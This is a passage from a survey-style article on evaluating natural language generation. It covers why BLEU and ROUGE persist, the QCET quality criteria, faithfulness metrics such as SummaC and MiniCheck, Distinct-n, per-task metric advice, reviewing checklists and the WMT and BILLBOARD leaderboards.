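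Now suppose a paper can report both metrics. Its author gets the quality of the better metric, worth 2, and can compare the system with every other paper, worth 4. The total is 6, minus the effort of adding the second metric. The old metric alone is worth 5, so reporting both is better from the start if that extra effort counts for less than 1, even if nobody else does it.

Dropping the old metric is harder. An author who does so saves the cost of computing it but can no longer compare the system with papers that report only the old one. If the saving is s and the share of papers reporting the new metric is y, dropping the old metric pays when

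s > 4(1 − y), or y > 1 − s/4

With a saving of 0.5, the new metric must appear in more than 87.5% of papers. BLEU takes seconds to compute, so authors gain almost nothing by leaving it out. A saving of 0.1 may therefore be more realistic, which raises the threshold to 97.5%. Under the model, papers would report both metrics for a long time before the new one replaces the old.

The early data fit this well. In the hand count of translation papers from 2020 to 2023, only four did not report BLEU, so at least 32 of the 36 that reported COMET also reported BLEU.

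The model fits the 2025 data badly. COMET's 39% share in Yang and colleagues' sample was far below either threshold, yet about 38% of the translation papers did not use BLEU. The mix of papers in the sample may explain part of this. Some authors may also have used an LLM judge or not cared about comparison with older work, and the model doesn't account for such differences because it treats all authors alike.

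The model also can't easily explain why most translation papers still lacked COMET, even though adding it takes little effort. Authors may get less credit for a better metric than the example assumes. If reviewers take little interest in validity, the new metric's quality might be worth 1.1 to an author instead of 2, and reporting both metrics would be worthwhile only if the extra effort were below 0.1. Downloading a large network and learning to use it could easily take more than that. If so, the lack of interest in validity that Reiter sees in reviewers slows the adoption of new metrics more than it protects old ones.

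### Causes inferred from usage counts

Lock-in is an inference. The counts of papers using BLEU and COMET fit this explanation, but no study has asked authors whether they would drop BLEU if others did. Several other social explanations are also inferences.

Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers choose metrics by "popularity or tradition" instead of by the quality they want to measure. Their evidence is that BLEU and ROUGE appear in papers on all four main tasks, alongside many different quality criteria. The conclusion may well be right, and it agrees with the 2022 survey, but these counts can't show whether researchers chose a metric out of habit or for other reasons.

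Schmidtová and colleagues call automatic metrics a "de facto prerequisite" because few recent papers use human evaluation alone. But published papers can't show whether a paper without automatic scores would be rejected. Authors may add these scores to a human evaluation simply because they take little effort to compute. At specialist NLG venues, 10.8% of papers over all years used human evaluation alone, so at least some reviewers have accepted papers without automatic scores.

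Libovický suggests that translation researchers copied the 2014 and 2015 papers that founded neural translation. This could explain the fall in significance testing, since the timing fits, but not BLEU's dominance, which is older.

Public archives of peer reviews could provide more direct evidence on at least one of these causes. Researchers could count how often reviewers ask for BLEU or ROUGE and how often they question these metrics, and could check whether papers without them get lower review scores. Marie and colleagues took their example from such an archive, so researchers already have material for a first count.

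## Choosing a metric for a named quality

Many authors report BLEU or ROUGE by convention without saying what the scores are meant to show. Yang and colleagues propose that authors first name the quality criterion they care about, then choose a metric that suits it and say in the paper which criterion it measures. For example, an author would write that QAFactEval measures factual consistency, not just "quality". This would also make metric inertia easier to identify, because readers need to know what an author wanted ROUGE to measure before they can tell whether a better metric exists.

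### How often papers name the quality

Two annotators working with Yang and colleagues read 50 papers, chosen at random from those in the survey that used automatic metrics. The papers mentioned metrics 183 times, and for each mention the annotators checked whether the paper stated which criterion the metric measured. One annotator found a stated criterion for 28% of the mentions and the other for 36%, but both found one for only 21%. In three papers (6%), both found a stated criterion for every metric.

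The annotators' agreement was moderate (kappa 0.49), which is understandable because a phrase like "we use BLEU to assess the responses" could be read as stating a criterion or not. But even the more generous annotator found no criterion for almost two-thirds of the mentions.

Authors were least likely to say which quality they were measuring when they used the most popular metrics. They named one for 12% of the mentions of BLEU, 11% of the mentions of ROUGE, and none of the mentions of BERTScore or METEOR. Depending on the paper, BLEU was used to measure coherence, content retention or relevance, and ROUGE was used to measure relevance, text reuse, or grammar and redundancy. Authors were clearer about metrics built for a single purpose, such as Distinct, which they used to measure diversity.

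BLEU can't measure all the qualities that authors have claimed it measures. For example, coherence depends partly on sentence order, but shuffling the sentences of a long text hardly changes its BLEU score.

Some of the missing explanations do no harm. Readers can guess that a translation paper uses COMET to measure translation quality, but it is harder to guess what BLEU is meant to measure in a dialogue paper.

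### Which metrics and criteria appear together

Fifty papers are a small sample, so Yang and colleagues also looked for patterns in all 3,334. They used what they call a likelihood ratio, which epidemiologists know as relative risk:

likelihood ratio = (share of papers with A that also have B) ÷ (share of papers without A that have B)

For example, 81.5% of translation papers report BLEU, compared with about 31% of other papers, a ratio of 2.63. A ratio of 1 would mean that BLEU was equally common in both groups.

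A high ratio can come from a handful of papers, as in the second row of this table:

| A | B | Share of papers with A that have B | Share of other papers that have B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (task) | Exact match (metric) | 136 of 462 (29.4%) | 90 of 2,872 (3.1%) | 9.4 |
| Coverage (metric) | Relative factual accuracy (criterion) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 25 of 1,689 (1.5%) | 9.2 |

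They therefore tested whether each pair occurred more often than chance would predict. The test compares the observed number of papers, O, with the number expected if A and B were unrelated, E, for each of the four combinations of having or lacking A and B:

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O ÷ E)

If question answering and exact match were unrelated, about 31 papers would have both, but 136 do, and G² is 292. For the other pair, 0.36 papers would be expected by chance and there are three, so G² is 8. That would be significant for a single test, but it isn't after correcting for the many pairs tested, some of which would seem related by coincidence.

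They then calculated the ratio for metrics and the criteria that people or LLM judges rated in the same papers. In dialogue papers with a human evaluation, authors who reported BLEU were twice as likely as the others to have people rate fluency. In both dialogue and summarisation, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR tended to appear with the same common criteria: coherence, fluency and relevance. The metrics and criteria most distinctive of a task rarely appeared together, and question answering had no significant pairs.

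Yang and colleagues conclude that authors choose their metrics and criteria largely independently of each other, and default to the most common ones each time. They seem right about the defaulting, but if the choices were independent, the ratio for BLEU and fluency would be 1, not 2. This may be because both belong to an older style of evaluation, since ratings of fluency became much less common in dialogue papers over the six years.

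A paper that reports BLEU and has people rate fluency isn't necessarily using BLEU to measure fluency. The authors may have asked people because BLEU doesn't measure it. The hand check of 50 papers is smaller, but it is better evidence that authors don't match metrics to qualities, because the annotators looked for what authors had written about each metric.

### Standard names for qualities

Naming a quality helps only if other people understand the name in the same way. Yang and colleagues found 7,418 different names for criteria in their sample, counting variants in spelling and capitalization separately. They sorted the names using QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy, which Anya Belz and colleagues at Dublin City University first released in 2024.

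Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, give three more examples of how the meaning of "fluency" varies. One paper asked for judgments of "the question fluency" without further explanation. Another used the word for grammar alone, and the third used it for grammar and logical sense together. In the chatbot evaluations covered by *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), nearly half of the uses of "fluency" actually referred to grammaticality or naturalness.

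This affects automatic metrics too, because researchers test them against human ratings. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, pointed out that it is generally unclear which human evaluations are comparable. A metric that matches "fluency" ratings in one study may not match them in the next, only because the second study's raters were judging grammar.

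QCET has 114 criteria, drawn from 933 evaluation experiments. For each experiment, Belz and colleagues asked what made one system count as better than another, and ignored details such as the number of participants. For example, eight people booked flights by talking to a system in one experiment, and 200 people searched the web in another. Both experiments measured how long the task took, so both belong under "task completion speed".

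Three questions determine where a criterion goes in the taxonomy:

- What does the evaluator compare the output with? It may be nothing, the input, a reference, or something outside the system, such as the facts or a user's behaviour.
- Is quality a matter of having few errors, of being good in a more general way, or of having a feature that is desirable only in some settings?
- Does the criterion concern the form of the text, its content or both?

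Grammaticality concerns form, and evaluators can count grammatical errors by reading only the output. They can also count inconsistencies with the input, but these are errors of content, and finding them requires reading the input too.

The question that raters answered matters more than the name a paper gives the quality. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025), Belz and colleagues discuss a study that reported "naturalness" but asked raters whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. They classify this quality as "native speaker likeness". The two qualities differ because a sentence that a native speaker could produce may still be unnatural in context, such as a question about an overdrawn bank account in the middle of a recipe.

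The same questions can guide a new evaluation. A company that wants short summaries of hotel descriptions might look for good grammar, the main selling points, no false or invented details, and a certain length. Each of these needs its own measurement. A higher BLEU score would mean only that the summaries were more like the references.

BLEU measures similarity to the reference text. An author following the advice to name the criterion could honestly name that one, but it would not support a claim that the translations were better or the summaries more accurate. The named criterion has to be the same one the paper draws its conclusion about.

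QCET standardises the names of quality criteria but doesn't certify metrics. A note in the longer account describes BLEU as working "particularly well" for translation accuracy, although the best LLM judges now do better. The taxonomy also leaves some ambiguity. Yang and colleagues used a language model to sort their criteria into it, giving it only their names. The model put "faithfulness" under consistency with the input but "factual consistency" under factual truth, though in summarisation both usually mean agreement with the source. Two people checked 155 of the model's choices and rated them 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5 on average, so most were sound, but the results for factual criteria need careful interpretation.

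Truth and consistency with the source are different qualities. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that if a summary adds a correct fact that the article doesn't mention, it is accurate but inconsistent with it. If the article is wrong, a consistent summary repeats the mistake.

### Checking a summary against its source

Researchers increasingly care about this kind of consistency. Schmidtová and colleagues found the term "faithfulness" in 1.7% of papers with a human evaluation in 2015 and 29.8% in 2025. It is also a quality that ROUGE measures badly. Suppose a news article has three sentences:

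1. The city council met on Monday.
2. Engineers told the council that they had found cracks in the bridge.
3. The council voted to close the bridge until repairs finish in May.

ROUGE-1 recall can be higher for a false summary than for a true one. For example, if the reference summary is "Engineers found cracks in the bridge. The council voted to close the bridge until May.", a system that writes the same two sentences with "March" instead of "May" matches 14 of the 15 words and scores 0.93. The true summary "The damaged bridge is shut until May" matches 4 of the 15 and scores 0.27.

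SummaC compares the summary with the article and needs no reference. It uses an entailment model, a network trained to estimate how likely it is that one sentence follows from another. The simpler version of SummaC has four steps:

- Split the article and the summary into sentences.
- Run the entailment model on every pair of an article sentence and a summary sentence.
- For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability, which comes from the article sentence that supports it best.
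- Average these highest values.

With invented but plausible probabilities, the false summary might look like this:

| Article sentence | "Engineers found cracks in the bridge" | "The council voted to close the bridge until March" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Highest | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The summary's score is (0.97 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.51. With the right month, the second sentence might also score 0.97, which would bring the summary's score to 0.97. The researcher can also use the second sentence's low score to locate the error.

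Splitting the texts into sentences matters because entailment models mostly learn from single sentences. Laban and colleagues gave a model a whole article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence was false. The model's estimated probability that the summary followed from the article was 0.91. When they compared each summary sentence with each article sentence, the highest probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04.

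Averaging can hide a false sentence in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.97 and a false one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.88, so it is safer to check the lowest sentence score as well. SummaC also checks for support in one article sentence at a time, so it can miss support for claims that depend on several.

QAFactEval checks for the same errors by comparing answers to questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, reason that if a summary is consistent with its source, a question should get similar answers from both. Here a program might generate the question "Until when will the bridge be closed?" The summary gives March and the article gives May, so the answers conflict. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, found that performance depends heavily on how the program writes the questions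 and decides whether a text can answer them. With better components, their metric improved on earlier question-based ones by 14% on average.

The question-based metrics available in 2021 were slow. Laban and colleagues timed two of them at 23 and 34 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC on the same hardware.

### How accurate these checks are

Laban and colleagues tested SummaC on six collections of news summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a metric's accuracy on the consistent summaries and its accuracy on the inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. The simple version, which uses only the highest entailment score for each sentence, scored 72.1%. A second version, which learns to use all the entailment scores for a sentence, scored 74.4%.

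Those summaries came from systems built before 2022, which made different mistakes from today's language models. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, ran a later test with ten datasets, most of them containing text by language models of the time. The table shows balanced accuracy on three of the datasets and the average over all ten:

| Metric | News summaries | Interview summaries | Long answers to questions | Average of ten |
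|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned version | 65.2 | 63.7 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| QAFactEval | 54.3 | 61.3 | 80.6 | 66.5 |
| SummaC, simple version | 51.1 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck | 69.9 | 73.6 | 85.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 75.3 |

The news summaries came from older specialised systems and the interview summaries from language models. On the news summaries, three of the metrics did little better than guessing. The learned version of SummaC, which was the better version in 2021, had the lowest average in this test. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because Laban and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each dataset, while this test used a fixed one. But Tang and colleagues report similar results with tuned cut-offs.

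MiniCheck and this benchmark come from the same researchers, which is a reason for some caution about MiniCheck's lead. They designed MiniCheck to handle claims that depend on several sentences. In one example, a summary reports that experts dispute the airlines' claim that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the interview, the expert accepts the claim about weather and rejects only the one about labour. To teach a small model to notice such errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences together. They then removed one of the two sentences so that the document no longer supported the claim.

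The resulting model almost matched GPT-4 on average. Checking all 13,000 test items cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The comparison dates from 2024, though, and current language models are much stronger. MiniCheck was also trained only on English data, and Tang and colleagues did not test it systematically in other languages.

When errors are rare, a metric with 75% accuracy produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported and the metric classifies 75% of each kind correctly. It flags about 38 of the unsupported sentences, but also about 238 of the 950 supported ones, so only about 14% of the flagged sentences are unsupported. The metric can still help compare systems, but it shrinks the differences between them. If 5% of one system's sentences and 10% of another's are unsupported, the metric flags 27.5% of the first system's sentences and 30% of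 the second's.

### Measuring diversity with Distinct-n

Dialogue systems used to give dull replies such as "I don't know" to almost everything. Distinct-n measures this kind of repetition:

Distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the outputs) ÷ (total number of words in the outputs)

If a chatbot answers three questions with "I don't know", it produces nine words but only three distinct ones, so Distinct-1 is 3/9, or 0.33. It produces two distinct word pairs, so Distinct-2 is 2/9, or 0.22. Three replies with no repeated words would have a Distinct-1 of 1.

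Distinct-n doesn't measure whether replies make sense, so random words can score as high as sensible replies. It also tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words like "the" keep recurring while the total word count rises. Researchers should therefore compare systems only on similar amounts of text.

Belz and colleagues classify diversity as a feature, which means more of it isn't always better. Varied replies are welcome in casual conversation, but a system that gives medical instructions should probably word the same advice the same way each time. Distinct-n is a good match for diversity, but authors still have to explain why their system's output should be diverse.

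### Advice for four tasks

Yang and colleagues turn these ideas into recommendations for the four most common tasks in their sample:

| Task | Quality | Recommended | Not as main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Adequacy and overall quality | COMET, MetricX-25 | BLEU |
| Dialogue | Diversity | Distinct-n, Self-BLEU | BLEU |
| Dialogue | Engagement, appropriateness | LLM judge with human ratings | ROUGE |
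| Dialogue | Safety | LLM judge with human testers | None listed |
| Summarisation | Consistency with the source | SummaC, UniEval | ROUGE |
| Summarisation | Factual accuracy | QAFactEval, MiniCheck | ROUGE, BERTScore |
| Summarisation | Coherence, redundancy | MoverScore, BARTScore | BLEU |
| Summarisation | Coverage | LLM judge, with ROUGE second | None listed |
| Question answering | Correct meaning | LLM judge, AlignScore | Exact match, F1 |
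| Question answering | Factual accuracy | MiniCheck, AlignScore | BERTScore |

They chose metrics that had a strong statistical association with the task or criterion and were backed by outside validation studies. Of these, only the validation studies can justify a recommendation. Exact match is more than nine times as common in question answering as elsewhere, yet they advise against relying on it. The same ratio for COMET in translation is 19, but a high ratio was inevitable because COMET can score only translations.

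A low ratio is likewise poor evidence against a metric. About 31% of papers on other tasks use BLEU, so even if every translation paper used it, the ratio would be only 3.2. The actual ratio of 2.63 is close to that limit, and it is low mainly because BLEU is popular for other tasks. Evidence against BLEU has to come from comparing its scores with human ratings.

For translation, those comparisons no longer support the advice well, since COMET and MetricX-25 both did worse than BLEU at WMT25. Yang and colleagues also treat LLM judges only as a useful addition for comparing systems, although the best judges came first at WMT25. Their further advice to check a judge of terminology or style against experts' error annotations on the same test set is still sound.

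The dialogue advice is more convincing because it does not depend on a reference. Forty-seven of the dialogue papers used an LLM judge, mostly GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with explicit safety criteria. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping human evaluation for safety even if authors drop it for everything else. That is sensible, since a judge that misses a few harmful replies could make a dangerous system look safe.

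In summarisation, the table separates consistency with the source from factual accuracy and recommends different metrics for each. But SummaC, QAFactEval and MiniCheck all check a text against a document, and none of them checks whether the document is true. To show that a summary is true, authors need a reliable source or a person who knows the subject.

QAFactEval also looks like a weak choice beside MiniCheck, which scored eight points higher on average in the 2024 test. A researcher who adopted QAFactEval in 2026 because a survey recommended it, without checking for a better metric, would start a new case of metric inertia.

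Yang and colleagues' recommendations for coherence are the hardest to defend. They recommend MoverScore (2019) and BARTScore (2021), which they call well validated, and advise against using an LLM judge. But MoverScore compares the vectors of an output's words with those of a reference, so shuffling a summary's sentences would probably change its score little. They have some reason to distrust LLM judges, because in the papers they read, the judges' coherence ratings often agreed poorly with people's. However, they give no comparable figures for MoverScore or BARTScore.

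In question answering, replacing exact match helps with correct answers that are worded differently, but checking the facts is harder. In the test by Tang and colleagues, MiniCheck and AlignScore scored about 85% on one set of long answers. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, MiniCheck and GPT-4 scored only 59% and AlignScore 58%. A metric that works for one kind of question may be nearly useless for another.

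Few researchers have followed this approach so far. AlignScore and MetricX-25 are about as rare as SummaC and QAFactEval, appearing in 19 and 12 papers. Fewer people have therefore had a chance to find faults in these metrics, though low use doesn't make the metrics less valid. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting them beside ROUGE as a realistic first step.

LLM judges may make some single-purpose metrics unnecessary, because one model can assess many qualities if the prompt defines each one. But writing "rate the coherence" in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the score reflects coherence. Researchers can test this, for a judge or any other metric, by changing one quality at a time. If they shuffle the sentences of a good summary, its coherence score should fall. If they only change a date in the summary from "May" to "March", its consistency score should fall and its fluency score should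 stay the same.

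## Standard protocols and what has changed practice

Several groups have turned advice on evaluation into guidelines and checklists, most of them voluntary. The exception is the checklist that authors must complete when they submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer review system for ACL, EMNLP and related conferences.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
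| Howcroft and colleagues (2020) | A standard sheet describing each human evaluation | Authors |
| Marie and colleagues (2021) | In translation papers, more evidence than BLEU, a significance test, comparable scores and identical data | Authors and reviewers |
| *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) | A reason for each metric, its settings, the system's outputs and the code | Authors, with conferences possibly requiring the code |
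| Yang and colleagues (2026) | A metric suited to a named quality, and a check of any LLM judge | Authors |
| ACL Rolling Review (current) | The program, model and settings behind each score | Reviewers and conference chairs |

### What the rules would change

The human evaluation sheets that Howcroft and colleagues proposed would help researchers choose between BLEU and COMET only indirectly. Researchers test metrics against human ratings, so they need to know what the raters were judging.

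Yang and colleagues' checklist has six questions for authors, two each on choosing metrics, matching them to the quality being measured, and using LLM judges. One is whether the paper includes a "semantic metric", with BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT as examples. An author could satisfy it by adding BERTScore to a table of ROUGE scores and still base the conclusion on ROUGE. Under the checklist, authors should also treat overlap metrics as secondary in open-ended work, but they decide for themselves whether they have done so.

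*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* is stricter about old metrics. It says authors should leave out any metric that shows no link with human judgment or a specific quality, or at least move it to an appendix. The paper also suggests that conferences could require code and other resources with the final version of each accepted paper, and check them. Checks matter because promised code is sometimes unavailable. Of the 2023 papers in the survey, 17.9% of those from ACL and 6.8% of those from INLG promised code that readers could not get, for example because the link was dead or the repository was empty. About half of the released code had no installation instructions.

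Only ACL Rolling Review has any power over publication. It asks authors who used an existing evaluation package, such as one for ROUGE, whether they reported the implementation and settings, but not why they chose the metric. The guidance for another question, about "intended use", covers licences and access conditions, not whether BLEU suits chatbots.

Authors may answer "no" to any checklist question if they justify it. A "no" is not grounds for rejection, but a paper will be rejected without review if its authors systematically fail to give justifications or point to the relevant sections. Since December 2024, reviewers have been able to flag egregious violations, such as answering "yes" to everything. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that conferences would publish the completed checklists with accepted papers,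 so readers can now compare the answers with the text.

Asking authors about their settings doesn't guarantee that they report them. ACL used a version of this checklist in 2023, yet *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* found that authors disclosed which program they used for only 42.6% of metric uses at ACL that year, and 34.2% at INLG. The stricter penalties came later, so reporting may have improved since.

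ACL Rolling Review's instructions for reviewers could help authors who want to drop BLEU. Under these instructions, an extra experiment is only "nice-to-have" unless the paper's claim depends on it, and authors can report reviews that ignore this. An author whose claim rests on human judgments could object if a reviewer demanded BLEU scores out of habit. The rule doesn't protect an author who relies on BLEU alone, because a reviewer can argue that the claim needs better evidence.

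### Scoring an invented paper

Marie and colleagues turned their guideline into four questions worth one point each. They intended authors to score their own papers and conference committees to use the scores to identify trustworthy papers.

Suppose a paper presents a new way to train German–English translation systems. The new system scores 31.2 on BLEU, and the authors' own baseline scores 30.4. The authors also copy a rival system's score of 30.6 from a 2022 paper. That paper doesn't explain how BLEU was computed, and its authors filtered their training data differently. For the two systems they built, the new paper's authors also report COMET, on which the new system is significantly better.

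| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper use human evaluation, or a metric that agrees with people better than BLEU does? | Yes, COMET | 1 |
| Does it test for statistical significance? | Yes | 1 |
| Did the authors compute all the scores, or make sure that copied ones are comparable? | No | 0 |
| Did all the compared systems use exactly the same data? | No | 0 |

The paper gets two points out of four. It could get all four without a new experiment by deleting the comparison with the rival. That seems right, since its experiments would then support all its claims.

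The first question has a loophole, though. A paper earns the point for using a better metric even if the result doesn't support its claim, such as when the new system has a lower COMET score than the baseline.

Whether COMET deserves the point also depends on the year. It clearly did in 2022, but at WMT25 its scores agreed with human judgments less well than BLEU's did. The question doesn't name a metric, so it can stay the same when the evidence changes, but authors and reviewers need up-to-date tests to answer it.

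### How often researchers followed good advice

Gehrmann and colleagues checked 66 papers from ACL, EMNLP and INLG in 2021 against their own recommendations for evaluation. The papers followed 27% of them on average, and individual papers ranged from 6.5% to 58.1%. These are some of the results, leaving out papers to which a recommendation didn't apply:

| Recommendation | Papers that followed it |
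|---|---|
| Evaluate on several datasets | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Run a human evaluation | 48 of 66 (73%) |
| Combine different kinds of metrics | 36 of 63 (57%) |
| Give a reason for the choice of metrics | 20 of 66 (30%) |
| Run significance tests on human ratings | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Release the system's outputs on the test set | 2 of 65 (3%) |
| Estimate how many human ratings are needed | 0 of 48 |

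The 27% is probably a little low. The papers' individual rates are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that recommendations counted as not followed even when they didn't apply to a paper. Of the 1,649 judgments in the full table where the recommendation did apply, 534 (32%) were positive. But the annotators checked only whether each practice was present, so a poor reason for choosing a metric counted as much as a good one.

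The 2021 papers came out before the recommendations, so the check is a baseline and doesn't show whether the advice works. But much of the advice was already old when those papers appeared. In machine translation, significance tests became much rarer after 2016 although the case for them had not weakened, which suggests that good practice can fade when nobody requires it.

Guidelines also don't explain every improvement. Marie and colleagues found that 82.1% of translation papers from 2019 and 2020 relied on BLEU alone. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, put the share at 68% for papers from NAACL and ACL in 2021. If that fall is real, the guideline by Marie and colleagues didn't cause it, because the guideline appeared at ACL 2021 alongside many of those papers. The two groups also selected papers differently, which may explain part of the gap.

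In the 66 papers, researchers mostly followed the advice that made their own results more convincing. They rarely did things that mainly help others, such as releasing outputs, even though this takes little effort. Gehrmann and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because metric developers need outputs and human ratings from system builders, who gain little from providing them. They conclude that practice will change only if reviewers hold authors to the recommendations.

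### Yearly tests at WMT

Translation researchers do have a regular supply of outputs and ratings. Each year, teams enter their systems in WMT's translation contest, and metric developers score the translations. The organisers then compare the metrics' scores with new human ratings. New ratings matter because a metric that worked on older systems may fail on newer ones, as COMET's fall between 2022 and 2025 showed. Developers can also train new metrics on ratings from earlier years.

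The contest ran throughout the 2010s, yet nearly every translation paper in that period used BLEU and hardly any used the contest's new metrics. Kasai and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers test their metrics only on translations from that year's contest, so anyone who builds a system later has to install and run the metric, or even write the program. They add that system builders can't easily tell which of the many new metrics is most reliable for their task.

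### BILLBOARD: ranking systems and metrics together

Kasai and colleagues designed BILLBOARD, a leaderboard that does this work for system builders. An ordinary leaderboard ranks systems by a metric that its organisers chose at the start. BILLBOARD accepts both systems and metrics:

- A system builder uploads a file of outputs, and BILLBOARD scores it with every metric it has stored.
- A metric developer uploads a program, and BILLBOARD measures how well its scores correlate with human ratings of individual texts.
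- The metric with the highest correlation ranks all the systems. If a better one arrives, it takes over and ranks the old systems again.

BILLBOARD stores all the outputs, so it can compare old and new systems on a new metric. This removes one of the main reasons to keep using BLEU.

It also combines three metrics into a single score. A regression chooses the metrics and their weights to match the human ratings as closely as possible. For Chinese–English translation, the result was:

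combined score = 1.72 × COMET-QE + 1.48 × COMET + 1.21 × BLEURT

COMET-QE is a version of COMET that doesn't need a reference. The combination can change whenever someone submits a metric, so each version has a signature that authors can report. These were the results in January 2022:

| Task | Systems | Metrics | Best single metric | Its correlation with people | Correlation of the combination |
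|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 19 | 15 | COMET | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| English–German translation | 17 | 11 | COMET | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| News summarisation | 26 | 15 | COMET | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Image captioning | 4 | 15 | RefCLIP-S | 0.45 | 0.45 |

COMET, a metric built for translation, ranked first in summarisation. Few summarisation researchers would have thought to try it, so testing every metric on every task can be useful. Combining metrics by regression helped with translation but did much worse than COMET alone in summarisation, which Kasai and colleagues attributed mainly to one unusual system that distorted the regression.

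They also measured how much each metric favours machine-written text over human-written text, after allowing for differences in the human ratings. For Chinese–English translation, the bias towards machine-written text was 0.62 standard deviations for BLEU, 0.27 for COMET and 0.13 for COMET-QE. They argue that researchers should update their metrics regularly as systems improve, because a metric with this bias can discourage developers from making systems write more like people.

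BILLBOARD updates the metric automatically, but it can't update the human ratings. If all the ratings are for systems from 2020, it will select the metric that best evaluates those systems, which may evaluate later ones poorly. New ratings are expensive, especially from experts, whom Kasai and colleagues preferred because fluent but inaccurate text sometimes misled crowdworkers.

The test set can also become outdated. In January 2022, the top summarisation system on a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles was Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article. Copying works well because news articles usually start with the main points, but a test on which copying comes first is of little use for comparing modern systems. Gehrmann and colleagues recommended abandoning the dataset.

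BILLBOARD did not become the standard way to evaluate text, and it is unclear whether anyone still submits systems or metrics to it. BLEU and ROUGE are still the most used metrics in translation and summarisation.

### Why COMET spread

COMET is the clearest case of a newer metric changing how translation researchers work. Kasai and colleagues found that only 5% of translation papers at NAACL and ACL in 2021 used COMET or a similar metric, and by 2025 COMET alone appeared in 39% of the translation papers that Yang and colleagues surveyed. No study has asked authors why they adopted it, but other metrics provide a rough comparison:

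| Metric | Tested yearly at WMT | Advantage over the old metric | Ease of use | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF in translation | Yes | Small | As easy as BLEU | Low up to 2020 |
| COMET in translation | Yes | Large in 2022 | Needs a large network | 39% of papers in 2025 |
| BERTScore in summarisation | No | Very small | Needs a large network | Second to ROUGE |

Yearly tests and easy-to-use software were not enough to make chrF common. COMET was harder to run, but its advantage in agreement with human judgments was much bigger than chrF's, which probably helped it spread. However, BERTScore became common in summarisation even though it had no yearly test and agreed with human judgments hardly better than ROUGE did. Its users may have liked the idea of comparing meanings instead of words, or they may have followed other papers.

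Researchers will evidently adopt a new metric without good evidence that it is better. LLM judges spread even faster, and many authors used them without ever checking them. Yearly tests may therefore be more useful for helping researchers choose the right new metric than for getting them to try one.

The choices of contest organisers may have mattered too, but the evidence is thin. The WMT22 paper whose subtitle began "Stop Using BLEU" can't have started COMET's rise, because it came out in December 2022 and COMET was already the second most used translation metric that year. Organisers also use automatic metrics for preliminary rankings of the systems entered, and authors may copy their choice of metrics, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

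Co-reporting is the practice of giving an old metric's score next to a newer one's. Nearly all the early papers with COMET scores also gave BLEU scores. Gehrmann and colleagues encouraged this practice, advising translation researchers to combine an overlap metric, such as chrF or BLEU, with a learned one, such as COMET or BLEURT.

Co-reporting explains how COMET entered the results tables, but not why authors chose it over dozens of other metrics they could have added in the same way.

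### Why summarisation and dialogue have no equivalent

The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of human ratings. Gehrmann and colleagues note that most generation tasks lack a large collection of high-quality ratings. Researchers still reuse ratings from past summarisation contests, but these can't show how well a metric works on new systems.

For a long time, summarisation also lacked a good candidate to replace ROUGE. Gehrmann and colleagues describe three studies from 2020 and 2021 in which metrics based on word vectors did no better than ROUGE, though one of the research groups warned that the results were too uncertain for firm conclusions. Still, summarisation researchers had a better reason to keep ROUGE in 2021 than translation researchers had to keep BLEU. That reason became much weaker in 2023, when G-Eval agreed with human judgments far better than ROUGE did.

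A single ranking makes less sense for summaries than for translations. In ratings from a 2004 contest, the quality of a summary's language barely correlated with how much of the source's meaning it covered. A yearly test would therefore need separate ratings for each aspect of a summary, which would cost more. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest starting with shared annotation tasks for faithfulness, because many researchers now care about it and it needs a consistent definition.

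Dialogue systems are harder to compare than translation systems. In a translation contest, every system translates the same text, so raters can compare the results directly. When people talk freely with two chatbots, the conversations soon diverge. Organisers can give both chatbots the same conversation and ask for the next reply, but this wouldn't show whether a chatbot contradicts itself ten turns later. They can also have people hold full conversations with every system, but they would have to pay for new conversations each year.

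Until such tests exist, Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that conferences encourage authors to check LLM judges against human ratings and that reviewers expect these checks, especially for tasks on which nobody has checked a judge before. This is more realistic than a yearly contest because each group would need to rate only a sample of its own outputs.

### Whether a protocol could become the next outdated default

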